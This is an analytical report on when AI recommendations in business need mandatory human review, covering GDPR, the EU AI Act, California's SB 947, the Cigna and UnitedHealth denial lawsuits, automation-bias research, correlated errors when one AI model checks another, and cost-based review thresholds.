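The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, covers companies as well as governments. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

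Article 22 makes exceptions for such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. So a lender may be able to reject an applicant in seconds and involve an employee only after a complaint. This right of appeal doesn't help applicants who don't realize that the software made a mistake.

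The word "solely" matters even more, because a person's involvement can take a decision outside Article 22, though how much that person has to do is a separate legal question. A company that uses the same wording in its own rule should expect staff to satisfy it by simply signing off on decisions.

The EU's AI Act starts from how a system is used and lists high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment, credit, essential public services and critical infrastructure. The employment uses include filtering job applications and making decisions about promotion or dismissal. A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles individuals.

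Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In 2026, the EU postponed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses.

The Act requires that a person be able to step in, but for most systems it doesn't require anyone to approve each output before the company acts. An exception is biometric systems that identify people at a distance, for which two people must generally confirm a match separately. A European company could therefore comply with the oversight rules without making review mandatory.

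### California's rule on dismissals

California's SB 947, which became law on 30 September 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027, is narrower than the European rules but stricter in one respect. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), which the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, issued before the governor signed it. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that if a person takes part but the employer relies "primarily" on the system, the employer must arrange human review, notify the worker and give access to data.

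According to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), a person must both review and corroborate a decision when the system was the primary evaluator. Corrin would break the law if the warehouse worker's manager dismissed him solely because the fraud-detection tool had flagged him. If the manager also glanced at his shift records but relied mostly on the flag, someone would have to corroborate the accusation, perhaps by comparing the missing stock with the records of who was in the building.

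Deciding what "primarily" means is awkward. Corrin knows best how much weight its manager gave the flag, but it has a reason to understate that weight. Czech officials who had to estimate the value of their own contracts were in much the same position.

In 2025, California's legislature passed a broader version of this rule that also covered hiring and promotion, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. HR Dive reported that he objected to the burden on any business using "even the most innocuous tools". The new law, SB 947, leaves out hiring, so it doesn't require a company that lets software reject 450 of its 600 job applicants to review those rejections, though other laws may apply. The narrower rule spares employers a great deal of work but excludes decisions that affect far more people.

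### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Compulsory step | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses | Possible serious effect on life opportunities, safety or human rights | Review of the system or its intended use | Office of Responsible AI, with the project team |
| OpenAI's policy | Automated high-stakes action in a sensitive area | Human review | A person; a licensed professional for some advice |
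| Anthropic's 2025 update | Legal, financial, employment and similar output for consumers | Human in the loop, and disclosure of AI use | A qualified professional in the field |
| Canada's directive | Impact level III or IV | Human final decision | A government official |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Ban, with exceptions that often include human intervention on request | A person acting for the company |
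| EU AI Act | Listed high-risk use | Human oversight, with power to override or stop | A trained person with authority |
| California's SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based mainly on an automated system | Review and corroboration; a ban on sole reliance | A person acting for the employer |

Most of these rules depend on the type of decision or its effect on people, and several also depend on how far the software acts alone. None uses an amount of money as its trigger. Monetary thresholds appear mainly in companies' spending limits and in proposals such as the State Bank of India chairman's call for transaction limits on autonomous systems.

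Classifying decisions by type is practical because staff can easily tell whether they are dismissing someone, and they can't split a dismissal into two smaller ones to stay below a limit. But a list covers only the decisions its drafters thought of. It also treats every decision in a category alike unless it adds a test of seriousness, and someone must then judge what counts as "high-stakes" or "significant", which the list was supposed to make unnecessary.

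Rules about automated decisions miss the influence that AI has before a person decides. If a summary leaves out an unlimited liability, the manager who signs the contract has still made the decision herself, so a ban on fully automated decisions doesn't help her. Reviews of whole systems, like Microsoft's, might reveal that a summarizer tends to omit liabilities, but they can't establish whether it omitted one from the summary she read.

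A money threshold would require review of large commitments that affect nobody's legal rights, but not of the flagged warehouse worker's case, which is the kind most of these rules were written to cover.

### Corrin's three decisions

Almost none of the rules in the table apply to Corrin's largest decision, the $200m acquisition. The directors make the final choice, so the purchase is not an automated action under OpenAI's policy or a solely automated decision under the GDPR. Valuing a competitor is not on the AI Act's list, and Anthropic's 2025 rules exclude output that stays between businesses. Canada's directive applies only to the government. If Corrin adopted it voluntarily, the purchase would probably reach level III because it would be hard to reverse. But the compulsory step at that level is for a person to make the final decision, which Corrin's approval limits already require, so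 the directors could comply without anyone checking the sales forecast.

The result is the same for the $400,000 seal contract, because a purchasing manager signs it and the suppliers are companies. The price comparison could be wrong without breaking any of these rules.

The refund agent comes closer to needing review because it acts alone, but a $50 refund for a spare part is unlikely to count as high-stakes under OpenAI's rules or as a significant effect under the GDPR. The GDPR also protects individuals, and many of Corrin's customers are companies. Microsoft's procedure is the most likely to require a review of the agent, since Copilot Cowork needed one because of what it could do. A review of the refund agent would cover the agent as a whole rather than each payment.

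The dismissal of one warehouse worker could trigger more of these rules than all three of Corrin's main decisions. That makes sense for rules meant to protect people from companies. The worker can't negotiate how Corrin uses its fraud tool, whereas Corrin's directors can order a check of the acquisition memo at any time. Corrin could use the legal categories as a minimum, but it would still have to decide how much of its own money must be at risk before a decision requires review.

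## What a review must include to catch an error

Whatever amount Corrin picks, the rule will protect the company only if the review can find and stop a bad recommendation. JPMorgan's mandatory approval failed to do that. A company therefore has to specify what reviewers must do, as well as when a review is required.

### What a review can change

A review must be able to change what the company does. Comments that arrive after Corrin's purchasing manager has signed the seal contract, or that could not have changed the manager's decision to sign it, do not count as a review.

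Companies often mistake other activities for review. Sign-off records that someone accepts responsibility for a decision, but that person can sign without learning anything about the AI output. Monitoring means watching a system run and stepping in when something looks wrong, by which time some errors have taken effect. A second opinion gives the decision-maker another answer to the same question, but nobody has to resolve a disagreement. For example, Corrin's chief executive could get a lower sales forecast from an outside adviser and ignore it. That forecast becomes part of a review if the purchase can't go ahead until someone has explained why the two forecasts differ.

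Describing how well a review works takes two numbers. The first is the catch rate, the share of materially wrong recommendations that the review detects and stops. The second is how often the reviewer makes a false override, which means rejecting a recommendation that was right. Both are needed because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations and ten are wrong. A reviewer corrects six of the ten, but also replaces nine of the 90 good ones with worse decisions. The reviewer has caught 60% of the errors, yet there are now 13 wrong decisions instead of ten. The review could still be worthwhile if the six corrected errors were much more serious than the nine new ones.

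### Five conditions

To catch an error, a reviewer needs time, expertise, access to the evidence, independence and the authority to say no. Effective challenge, the standard banks use to review models, already includes expertise, independence and standing. Time and evidence matter more when the reviewer judges a single output.

The reviewer needs enough time to redo the most important parts of the work, and expertise that matches the output. For example, the consulting firm BCG says a skilled claims adjuster should check the output of software that estimates repair costs for an insurer. The reviewer also needs evidence, meaning the documents behind the output. Someone who reads only the AI summary of Corrin's maintenance contract can't find the liability clause that the summary leaves out. BCG adds that when AI systems do supply evidence, they usually supply only evidence that supports their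 output.

A reviewer is independent if she gains nothing from a particular answer and doesn't share the assumptions that produced it. She has authority if she can halt the decision without first having to prove her case. BCG describes companies where reviewers must complete tedious paperwork to dispute an output, and says some may have a policy requiring staff to accept the output. BCG sells advice on this subject and relies on its experience with clients rather than measurements, but the failures it describes also appear in court papers and news reports.

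### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Doctors at Cigna, one of America's largest health insurers, denied claims without opening the patients' files, according to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. A system called PxDx checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one for which Cigna would pay for the test or treatment. If it wasn't, the system marked the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed the denials in batches.

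Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken her about five years of full-time work.

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual review, by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claim. Cigna's PxDx system made denials cheap, and the doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their cases.

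One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. A doctor outside the company, who had no stake in the outcome, then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings. It denied that its doctors reject cases without examining them. Cigna (2025) also denied in court that PxDx is an "algorithm". The system is more than a decade old and works from a list, so few people would now call it AI. But a doctor who approves its denials is in the same position as a manager who approves a chatbot's recommendations.

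Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that doctors using its PxDx algorithm fulfilled that promise. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), holding that the policy's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

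The court had to take the patients' allegations as true at that stage, so it has not established how the doctors worked. It also found that three of the six plaintiffs' claims never went through PxDx. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

### nH Predict and the freedom to disagree

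A reviewer with plenty of time may still have reasons not to disagree. UnitedHealth, another American insurer, owns naviHealth, whose nH Predict tool estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The tool compares the patient with a database of about six million others, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of the insurer. In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, patients and their families allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors to cut off payment for care.

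UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for its Optum division said that the tool helps inform families and care providers, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

The health publication STAT reported that managers had told clinical staff to aim to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's projection, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a projected 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the report is right, an employee who read a patient's records carefully and concluded that he needed another week would have missed her target by saying so.

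The lawsuit is also the source of a widely repeated claim that the tool has a 90% error rate. The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the other 9,980 denials may have been right more often. But with so few appeals, the company could not rely on them to correct errors that a reviewer had missed.

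In February 2025 a judge let the contract claims proceed because the insurer's documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) then required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how it evaluated and paid the staff who made care recommendations, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tool replaced doctors' judgement.

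### Citibank's three approvals

Reviewers can also all miss the same error, even without AI. In August 2020 Citibank was handling a loan for the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders $7.8m in interest, according to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). Its payment software, Flexcube, sent any payment out of the bank unless staff overrode that default, according to the law firm Cadwalader. Staff did not override it properly for the principal (the amount borrowed), most of which Revlon did not have to repay for another three years, so Citibank paid off the loan with its own money.

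Citibank had a "six-eye" procedure for such payments. A "maker" entered the details, a "checker" verified them and an "approver" made a final review, but none of them noticed the mistake, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake*. The bank discovered it the next day. Ten investment firms kept more than $500m, and a court at first allowed them to. The ruling was later overturned, and Citibank had settled with all ten by December 2022, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

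If each of three reviewers independently misses one error in five, all three will miss only one in 125. But if they all misunderstand the software in the same way, they will miss the same errors, and the second and third approvals will add nothing. Checking the total leaving the bank against the $7.8m in the instructions would have helped Citibank more than a fourth approver, because the payments to those ten firms alone were more than 60 times that amount.

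### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can cause a person to act on bad advice, which researchers call an error of commission, as when a director at Corrin accepts an inflated sales forecast. It can also cause a person to overlook a problem the machine did not flag, an error of omission, as when a Corrin manager misses the unlimited liability because it wasn't in the summary.

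Researchers disagree about what makes automation bias worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which studies pathologists' use of AI, describes mixed evidence on time pressure, and Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers followed wrong advice roughly as often with a time limit as without one. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes an influential account that attributes automation bias to how people divide their attention. If that account is right, reviewers will check least when they have other work to do, even if nobody is hurrying them.

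The size of the bias also depends on how researchers count it. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a strict measure that counts only cases where a person first reaches the right answer and then abandons it for the machine's wrong one. A company could use this measure if its reviewers recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI output.

The effort required to disagree also affects whether reviewers correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a more favourable view of AI. Many office systems make objecting more work than approving, because reviewers can approve with one click but must fill in a form to object.

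### Whether people improve AI decisions

A company considering mandatory review needs to know whether the AI with a reviewer makes better decisions than the AI alone. Much of the research on people working with AI instead measures whether the AI improves the person's decisions.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, while creative tasks went better. Combining the two tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when they were less accurate. Most of the experiments used older systems than the ones companies buy now, but the pattern still makes sense, because people who know less than the system can't easily tell which of its answers to reject.

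Medical trials since then have produced similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it, but they took longer and did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone. Reviews published in 2026 found that, on average, AI help improves clinicians' performance on several kinds of diagnosis, but results varied widely between studies and carried a substantial risk of bias.

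In a 2023 experiment that *AI Consilium* also describes, clinicians made less accurate diagnoses when they saw recommendations from a systematically biased AI, despite their expertise. Visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the effect.

A person can also pass on a model's bias while appearing to correct it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw a model's score before making their own decisions. Seeing the score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions because they anchored on the score.

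People solving puzzles in Shaw and Nave's study rejected only about a fifth of the wrong answers the AI gave them. Nobody had appointed them as reviewers, so a trained analyst with the source documents should do better. But a company would need evidence to assume its managers catch 90% of errors.

Review can still be worthwhile, because average accuracy counts every error equally, whereas Corrin might accept a few false overrides to avoid one ruinous acquisition. The experiments suggest giving reviewers the questions on which they have an advantage. Corrin's purchasing manager may know that the cheapest supplier delivers late every winter, which the bids don't mention, but she has no such advantage in checking whether the software added up 300 prices correctly.

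### AI systems as reviewers

A second AI model can read every page of every contract, and neither boredom nor fear of upsetting the chief executive will affect its review. It could be good at comparing the acquisition memo with the source documents if it receives both.

How well a second model catches errors depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models that both erred would pick the same one a third of the time if they chose at random. They did so 60% of the time. In another set of 349 models, with more possible answers per question, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

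That 60% applies only when both models are wrong, so it doesn't mean that a second model misses 60% of the first one's errors. In a hypothetical example, Corrin asks two models the same 1,000 questions, each gets 800 right, and Corrin investigates whenever their answers differ. The table compares models that err independently with models that fail on many of the same hard questions. In the second case, the second model also fails on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, a proportion chosen for illustration.

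| | Independent errors, random wrong answers | Shared errors, same wrong answer 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| First model's errors that Corrin investigates | 187 | 140 |
| First model's errors that slip through | 13 | 60 |
| First model's right answers that Corrin investigates needlessly | 160 | 100 |

More than four times as many mistakes get through when the AI reviewer shares errors with the model it checks. Shared errors also lead to fewer needless investigations, so a company that judged reviewers by how rarely they raise false alarms would choose the one that catches fewer mistakes. Whether or not the models share errors, a disagreement shows only that at least one of them is wrong, and a person still has to find out which.

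Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, tended to share more errors. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Another 2025 study, by Goel and colleagues, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Buying the best model from each of two suppliers may therefore protect less than it appears to, although better models also make fewer errors in total.

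The quality of the reviewing model also matters. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overrated weaker models because it accepted mistakes it shared with them, and it underrated stronger models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong itself. A company that saves money by having a cheaper, weaker model review a stronger one should expect the reviewer to overrule some correct answers.

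Adding more models also has limits. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants were rejected by all 20 employers, compared with about 0.3% if the choices had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all the agreement was error, but the models' choices were clearly not independent.

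AI reviewers may also defer to other software, as people do. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests whether language models that look for security flaws in code rely too heavily on the reassurances of a conventional scanning program. Corrin would run a similar risk if it showed its reviewing model the first model's conclusion. It would do better to give the reviewing model only the maintenance contract, ask for a list of liabilities, and compare that list with the summary. For a total or a date, a calculator or a database lookup is a better check than either model because it doesn't share their errors.

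### Legal tests of human involvement

Several legal rules apply only when software decides without a person, so regulators and courts have had to say how much a person must do for their involvement to count. California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making, which businesses must comply with from January 2027, contain one of the clearest tests. They cover significant decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans and healthcare. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

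Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data regulator, tells companies that reviewers should not routinely apply the system's recommendation, must weigh it against other factors, and need the authority and competence to go against it. According to BCG, the European Union's highest court similarly found in December 2023 that lending decisions nominally made by people were effectively automated because those people routinely relied on a credit score.

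California's three requirements match expertise, evidence and authority. They don't set a minimum review time or require the reviewer to be independent of whoever wants the decision. The judge in the Cigna case did consider time, under a different California law that reserves medical denials for qualified professionals. He reasoned that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, as the patients alleged, could not oversee the algorithm.

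A company could meet all these tests and still catch few errors, because the tests cover what the reviewer knows and is allowed to do, not how often the reviewer is right. Corrin could still use California's wording in its own rule, which would at least prevent anyone from counting a signature alone as a review.

### Changes that have evidence behind them

Asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the AI's reduces over-reliance, according to earlier research summarized in *Trusting the Tool*. Before opening the acquisition memo, Corrin's finance director could read the competitor's accounts and write down her own forecast of its sales in three years, say $80m to $95m. If the memo forecasts $120m, she would know to examine the assumptions behind that figure first.

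Her estimate could be the wrong one, and less reliance on AI doesn't guarantee better decisions. Making the estimate also takes some of the time the AI was supposed to save, so the method suits one large acquisition much better than 40,000 refunds.

Asking the AI to explain itself is less dependable. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task from scratch. A paragraph on why the competitor's sales will grow may only make the forecast more persuasive. A reference to clause 14.2 of a contract is more useful because the reviewer can read the clause in a minute, although it won't help her find a clause the AI left out.

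The data-labelling experiment supports making an output as easy to reject as to accept. Corrin could put the accept and reject buttons side by side and ask for a one-sentence explanation of either choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also suggests giving people accurate expectations of how a system performs. Corrin could give its reviewers a list of real errors the tool has made on similar contracts, which is probably more informative than a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

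BCG recommends comparing how often reviewers reject a system's output with how often tests found it to be wrong. If the system is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers reject only 5% of its output, they catch at most a quarter of the errors. A rejection rate of 20% would be less conclusive, because some of the output they reject might be correct.

Companies can measure the catch rate by planting errors. BCG recommends this practice but doesn't report how much it improves reviews. Someone adds a known mistake to the output, sees whether the reviewer finds it, and removes it before anyone acts on the output. The planted errors need to resemble the dangerous ones, so a missing liability clause is a better test than a misspelled name. Small samples give imprecise estimates. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. To measure false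 overrides, the company would also have to include output it knows is correct.

Corrin could rehearse the acquisition memo's review on a past deal whose outcome it knows. It would give the reviewers an AI memo with several planted errors and only the documents available at the time. Reviewers who remember how the deal turned out would have an unfair advantage, so Corrin should choose people who weren't involved.

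## Where the line should fall: the cost of review against the cost of error

Reviewing an AI recommendation makes financial sense when the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than the cost of the review. The calculation needs four quantities. Let p be the chance that the recommendation is materially wrong, d the catch rate, L the loss if the company acts on a wrong recommendation, and c the cost of the review, including any harm from delay. Review pays when

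p × d × L > c

Dividing both sides by p × d gives the stakes at which a review just breaks even:

L* = c / (p × d)

Suppose a review at Corrin takes five hours of an analyst's time at $100 an hour, and the delay costs another $100, so c is $600. If 4% of recommendations are materially wrong and the analyst catches half of those, the line falls at $30,000. At those stakes, 100 reviews would cost $60,000 and prevent an average of two errors of $30,000 each.

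The line is sensitive to both percentages. If the AI system improves and p falls to 1%, the line rises to $120,000. If p stays at 4% but the analyst catches only 10% of errors, the line rises to $150,000. A company whose reviewers catch so few errors could raise its threshold, but it would usually do better to improve the review.

L is the loss from an error, not the contract's price. If choosing the wrong supplier typically costs Corrin 15% of a contract's value, a $30,000 loss corresponds to a $200,000 contract. The $400,000 seal contract would then put $60,000 at risk, and a $600 review would prevent $1,200 in losses on average. L should be the average loss, because using the worst case would make almost every review look worthwhile.

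Each kind of review has its own break-even line. Suppose Corrin also has a quick check that costs $60 and catches 10% of errors. It breaks even at $15,000, half the line for the full review. The full review becomes the better choice at $33,750, where its catch rate, 40 percentage points higher, is worth the extra $540. Corrin could skip review below $15,000, use the quick check from there to $33,750, and use the full review above that.

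A proper review of the acquisition memo might cost $150,000, including the delay. With the same 4% chance of an error and 50% chance that review catches it, the review would break even if an error cost $7.5m. Overpaying for the competitor could cost $50m, so the review would prevent an average loss of $1m.

Reviewing a single $50 refund would take four minutes of an employee's time, which costs about $3, and would prevent an average loss of $1. But if there is a 2% chance that the agent misapplies the policy to every refund, it is worth spending $300 to check the first 100. Even if the employee had only a 50% chance of recognizing the mistake, the check would save Corrin about $20,000 on average.

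### When reviewers reject good advice

The basic rule leaves out false overrides. Let f be the chance that the reviewer rejects a recommendation that was right, and assume for now that each false override costs as much as an error. The net gain from a review is then

L × (p × d − (1 − p) × f) − c

Most recommendations are right, so even a small f causes a lot of harm. When p is 4%, a reviewer sees 24 right recommendations for every wrong one.

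| Chance of error (p) | Catch rate (d) | False overrides (f) | Break-even stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 50% | 0 | $30,000 |
| 1% | 50% | 0 | $120,000 |
| 4% | 10% | 0 | $150,000 |
| 4% | 50% | 1% | About $58,000 |
| 4% | 50% | 2% | $750,000 |
| 4% | 50% | 2.1% | None |

If f is above about 2.1%, the reviewer does more harm than good whatever the stakes, and the harm grows as the stakes rise. A board that orders another review because a decision is frightening may therefore make the expected outcome worse.

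A better AI system lowers the limit on f. If p falls from 4% to 1%, the highest tolerable rate of false overrides drops from about 2.1% to 0.5%. A reviewer with an f of 1% would have improved decisions on average before the change, but now makes them worse. So a company that upgrades its AI should test its reviewers again.

False overrides often cost less than errors. If Corrin's purchasing manager wrongly rejects the best seal supplier, she probably picks the second best. If each false override costs a tenth as much as an error, the line falls from $750,000 to about $33,000 when f is 2%. But a false override of the acquisition could mean losing a very profitable deal.

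### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula treats a 4% chance of losing $50m as equivalent to a certain loss of $2m. That is reasonable for a company that can absorb the loss and will make many similar decisions. If losing $50m would bankrupt Corrin, its owners might pay far more than $2m to avoid the risk, and the threshold should be lower for losses of that size. The formula also assumes that catching an error avoids the whole loss, which may not be true if Corrin has already announced the deal.

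The most doubtful assumption is that p doesn't depend on L. Large decisions are often also novel, and an AI system that compares routine bids well may be much worse at valuing a competitor. Suppose p is 12% for decisions unlike any Corrin has made before. If review still costs $600 and catches 50% of errors, then ignoring false overrides, the line for those decisions falls from $30,000 to $10,000.

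But novelty makes the reviewer's job harder too. If the catch rate falls to 10%, the threshold for novel decisions rises to $50,000. If the reviewer also has an f of 2%, and false overrides are as costly as errors, review isn't justified at any stakes. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help then. Corrin would need a reviewer who knows the subject, such as someone who has valued pump makers before.

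The chance of error, p, could also fall as the potential loss, L, rises, because staff take more care over the documents they give the AI. If p halved each time L doubled, p × L would stay the same, and companies could not use the size of a decision to tell whether it needed review. This case is extreme, but it shows that a stakes threshold depends on an assumption about errors as well as losses. Few companies have measured p even for routine decisions, so most thresholds set now are rough estimates.

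### Routing by confidence

A company could have a person review only the outputs to which the AI system assigns low confidence, instead of choosing them by stakes. The standard result, Chow's rule (1970), applies to software that sorts cases into categories and may decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and r for declining, the software should answer only when its probability of being right is above 1 − r. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which r is 0.2, so the software answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and otherwise declines.

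*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of declining differ from case to case, so the rule can take the stakes into account. Suppose that when the software declines, Corrin pays $600 for a review that always finds the right answer. Then r is $600 divided by the possible loss. For a $3,000 loss, r is 20%, so Corrin should act without review only if the software is more than 80% confident. For a $60,000 loss, r is 1%, and the software needs to be more than 99% confident.

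This is the rule p × L > c, assuming review catches every error. A stakes threshold is based on L and a confidence threshold on p, with the other quantity assumed fixed. If Corrin had good estimates of both, it should use their product.

It is difficult to get a good estimate of p from the system itself. Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls this impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are very inaccurate. A poorly calibrated system that is 99.5% confident in everything would send nothing to a reviewer in either of Corrin's examples.

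Confidence routing can work well when the AI's probabilities are reliable. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested it on fact-checking. They used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each of about 42,000 statements was true, then calibrated the estimates against the known answers. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans recruited online each judged 30 statements after seeing the AI's probability, and were allowed to look things up.

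People did better than the AI when it was unsure. When it gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, they were right 62% of the time. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy it. The researchers therefore designed a policy that lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and leaves the rest to people, and tested it on new participants in a second stage.

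| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, with its probability | 74.9% |

The best policy also used less than half as much human time per statement as having people judge everything with the AI's help. But it was only 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, and better AI may shrink that gain further. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, people should still judge 13.9% of the statements, but that this would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Having people judge every statement with Sol's help would reduce accuracy from 86.4% to about 83%. They predicted these last figures from the earlier participants'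 behaviour rather than running a new experiment.

Corrin could copy this method for the refund agent because it can find out whether past refunds were right. It has no comparable record of acquisitions to use in correcting a model's confidence. The experiment also counted every error equally, so it doesn't show what to do when the AI is 95% confident about a $200m purchase.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, tested a task closer to office work. One AI system answered questions about financial reports, and another scored the answers and sent weak ones back for revision. They aimed to release as many answers as possible without human review while keeping the error rate among the released answers below 5%. Simple rules that released answers with consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of the answers.

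An alternative is to have experts mark a sample of answers first, then use a statistical test to find which score and how many attempts are safe. As the experts marked more answers, the share of answers the system could release rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, with an error rate of about 1.2%. People still had to handle about three-quarters of the questions.

The test calculates how likely the experts' results would be if the true error rate were 5%. If a single release rule produced 59 answers and all were right, the chance of that result would be just under 5%, so a company could approve the rule with 95% confidence. If the company tested 20 rules at once and divided the 5% risk of approving a bad rule equally among them, each rule would need 117 right answers in a row, because at least one bad rule is more likely to pass by chance when 20 are tested. The guarantee holds only while the AI systems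 and the mix of questions stay the same, so a vendor's update would require a new test.

### Random samples and the auditors' method

A random sample is mainly useful for estimating p, which the other rules depend on. If Corrin checks 300 supplier comparisons thoroughly and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. A random sample also includes output with high confidence scores, so it can reveal errors that a confidence threshold would miss. But it is a poor way to stop errors. If Corrin reviews 5% of its AI output and catches half the errors in that sample, 97.5% of all errors still get through.

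Auditors often check every item above a threshold and sample the rest in proportion to value, so a $20,000 item is twice as likely to be checked as a $10,000 one. With a threshold of $100,000, Corrin would always check the seal contract. A $20,000 order would have a 20% chance of being checked, and a $50 refund would have a 1 in 2,000 chance. Corrin would check about 20 out of 40,000 refunds.

Sampling smaller orders in proportion to their value removes the abrupt cutoff that encourages staff to split orders. Under a $250,000 threshold alone, a manager who ordered the seals in two batches of $200,000 would avoid review completely. If Corrin also sampled smaller orders this way, each batch would have an 80% chance of selection, and both would escape review only 4% of the time. Understating an order's value would still reduce its chance of review, and an $18,000 contract with unlimited liability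 would probably escape it.

Auditors usually examine transactions that have already happened. To use their method for mandatory review, Corrin would have to select orders at random before anyone acts on them, and hold those orders until they are reviewed. Below the break-even line, these reviews cost more than the individual errors they stop. In return for the extra expense, Corrin would get an estimate of p, and staff couldn't be sure of avoiding a check.

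### When reviewers run out of time

Only a few people at Corrin know enough to do these reviews, so besides costing $600, each review takes time they could have spent on another one. The arithmetic so far has left out this limit.

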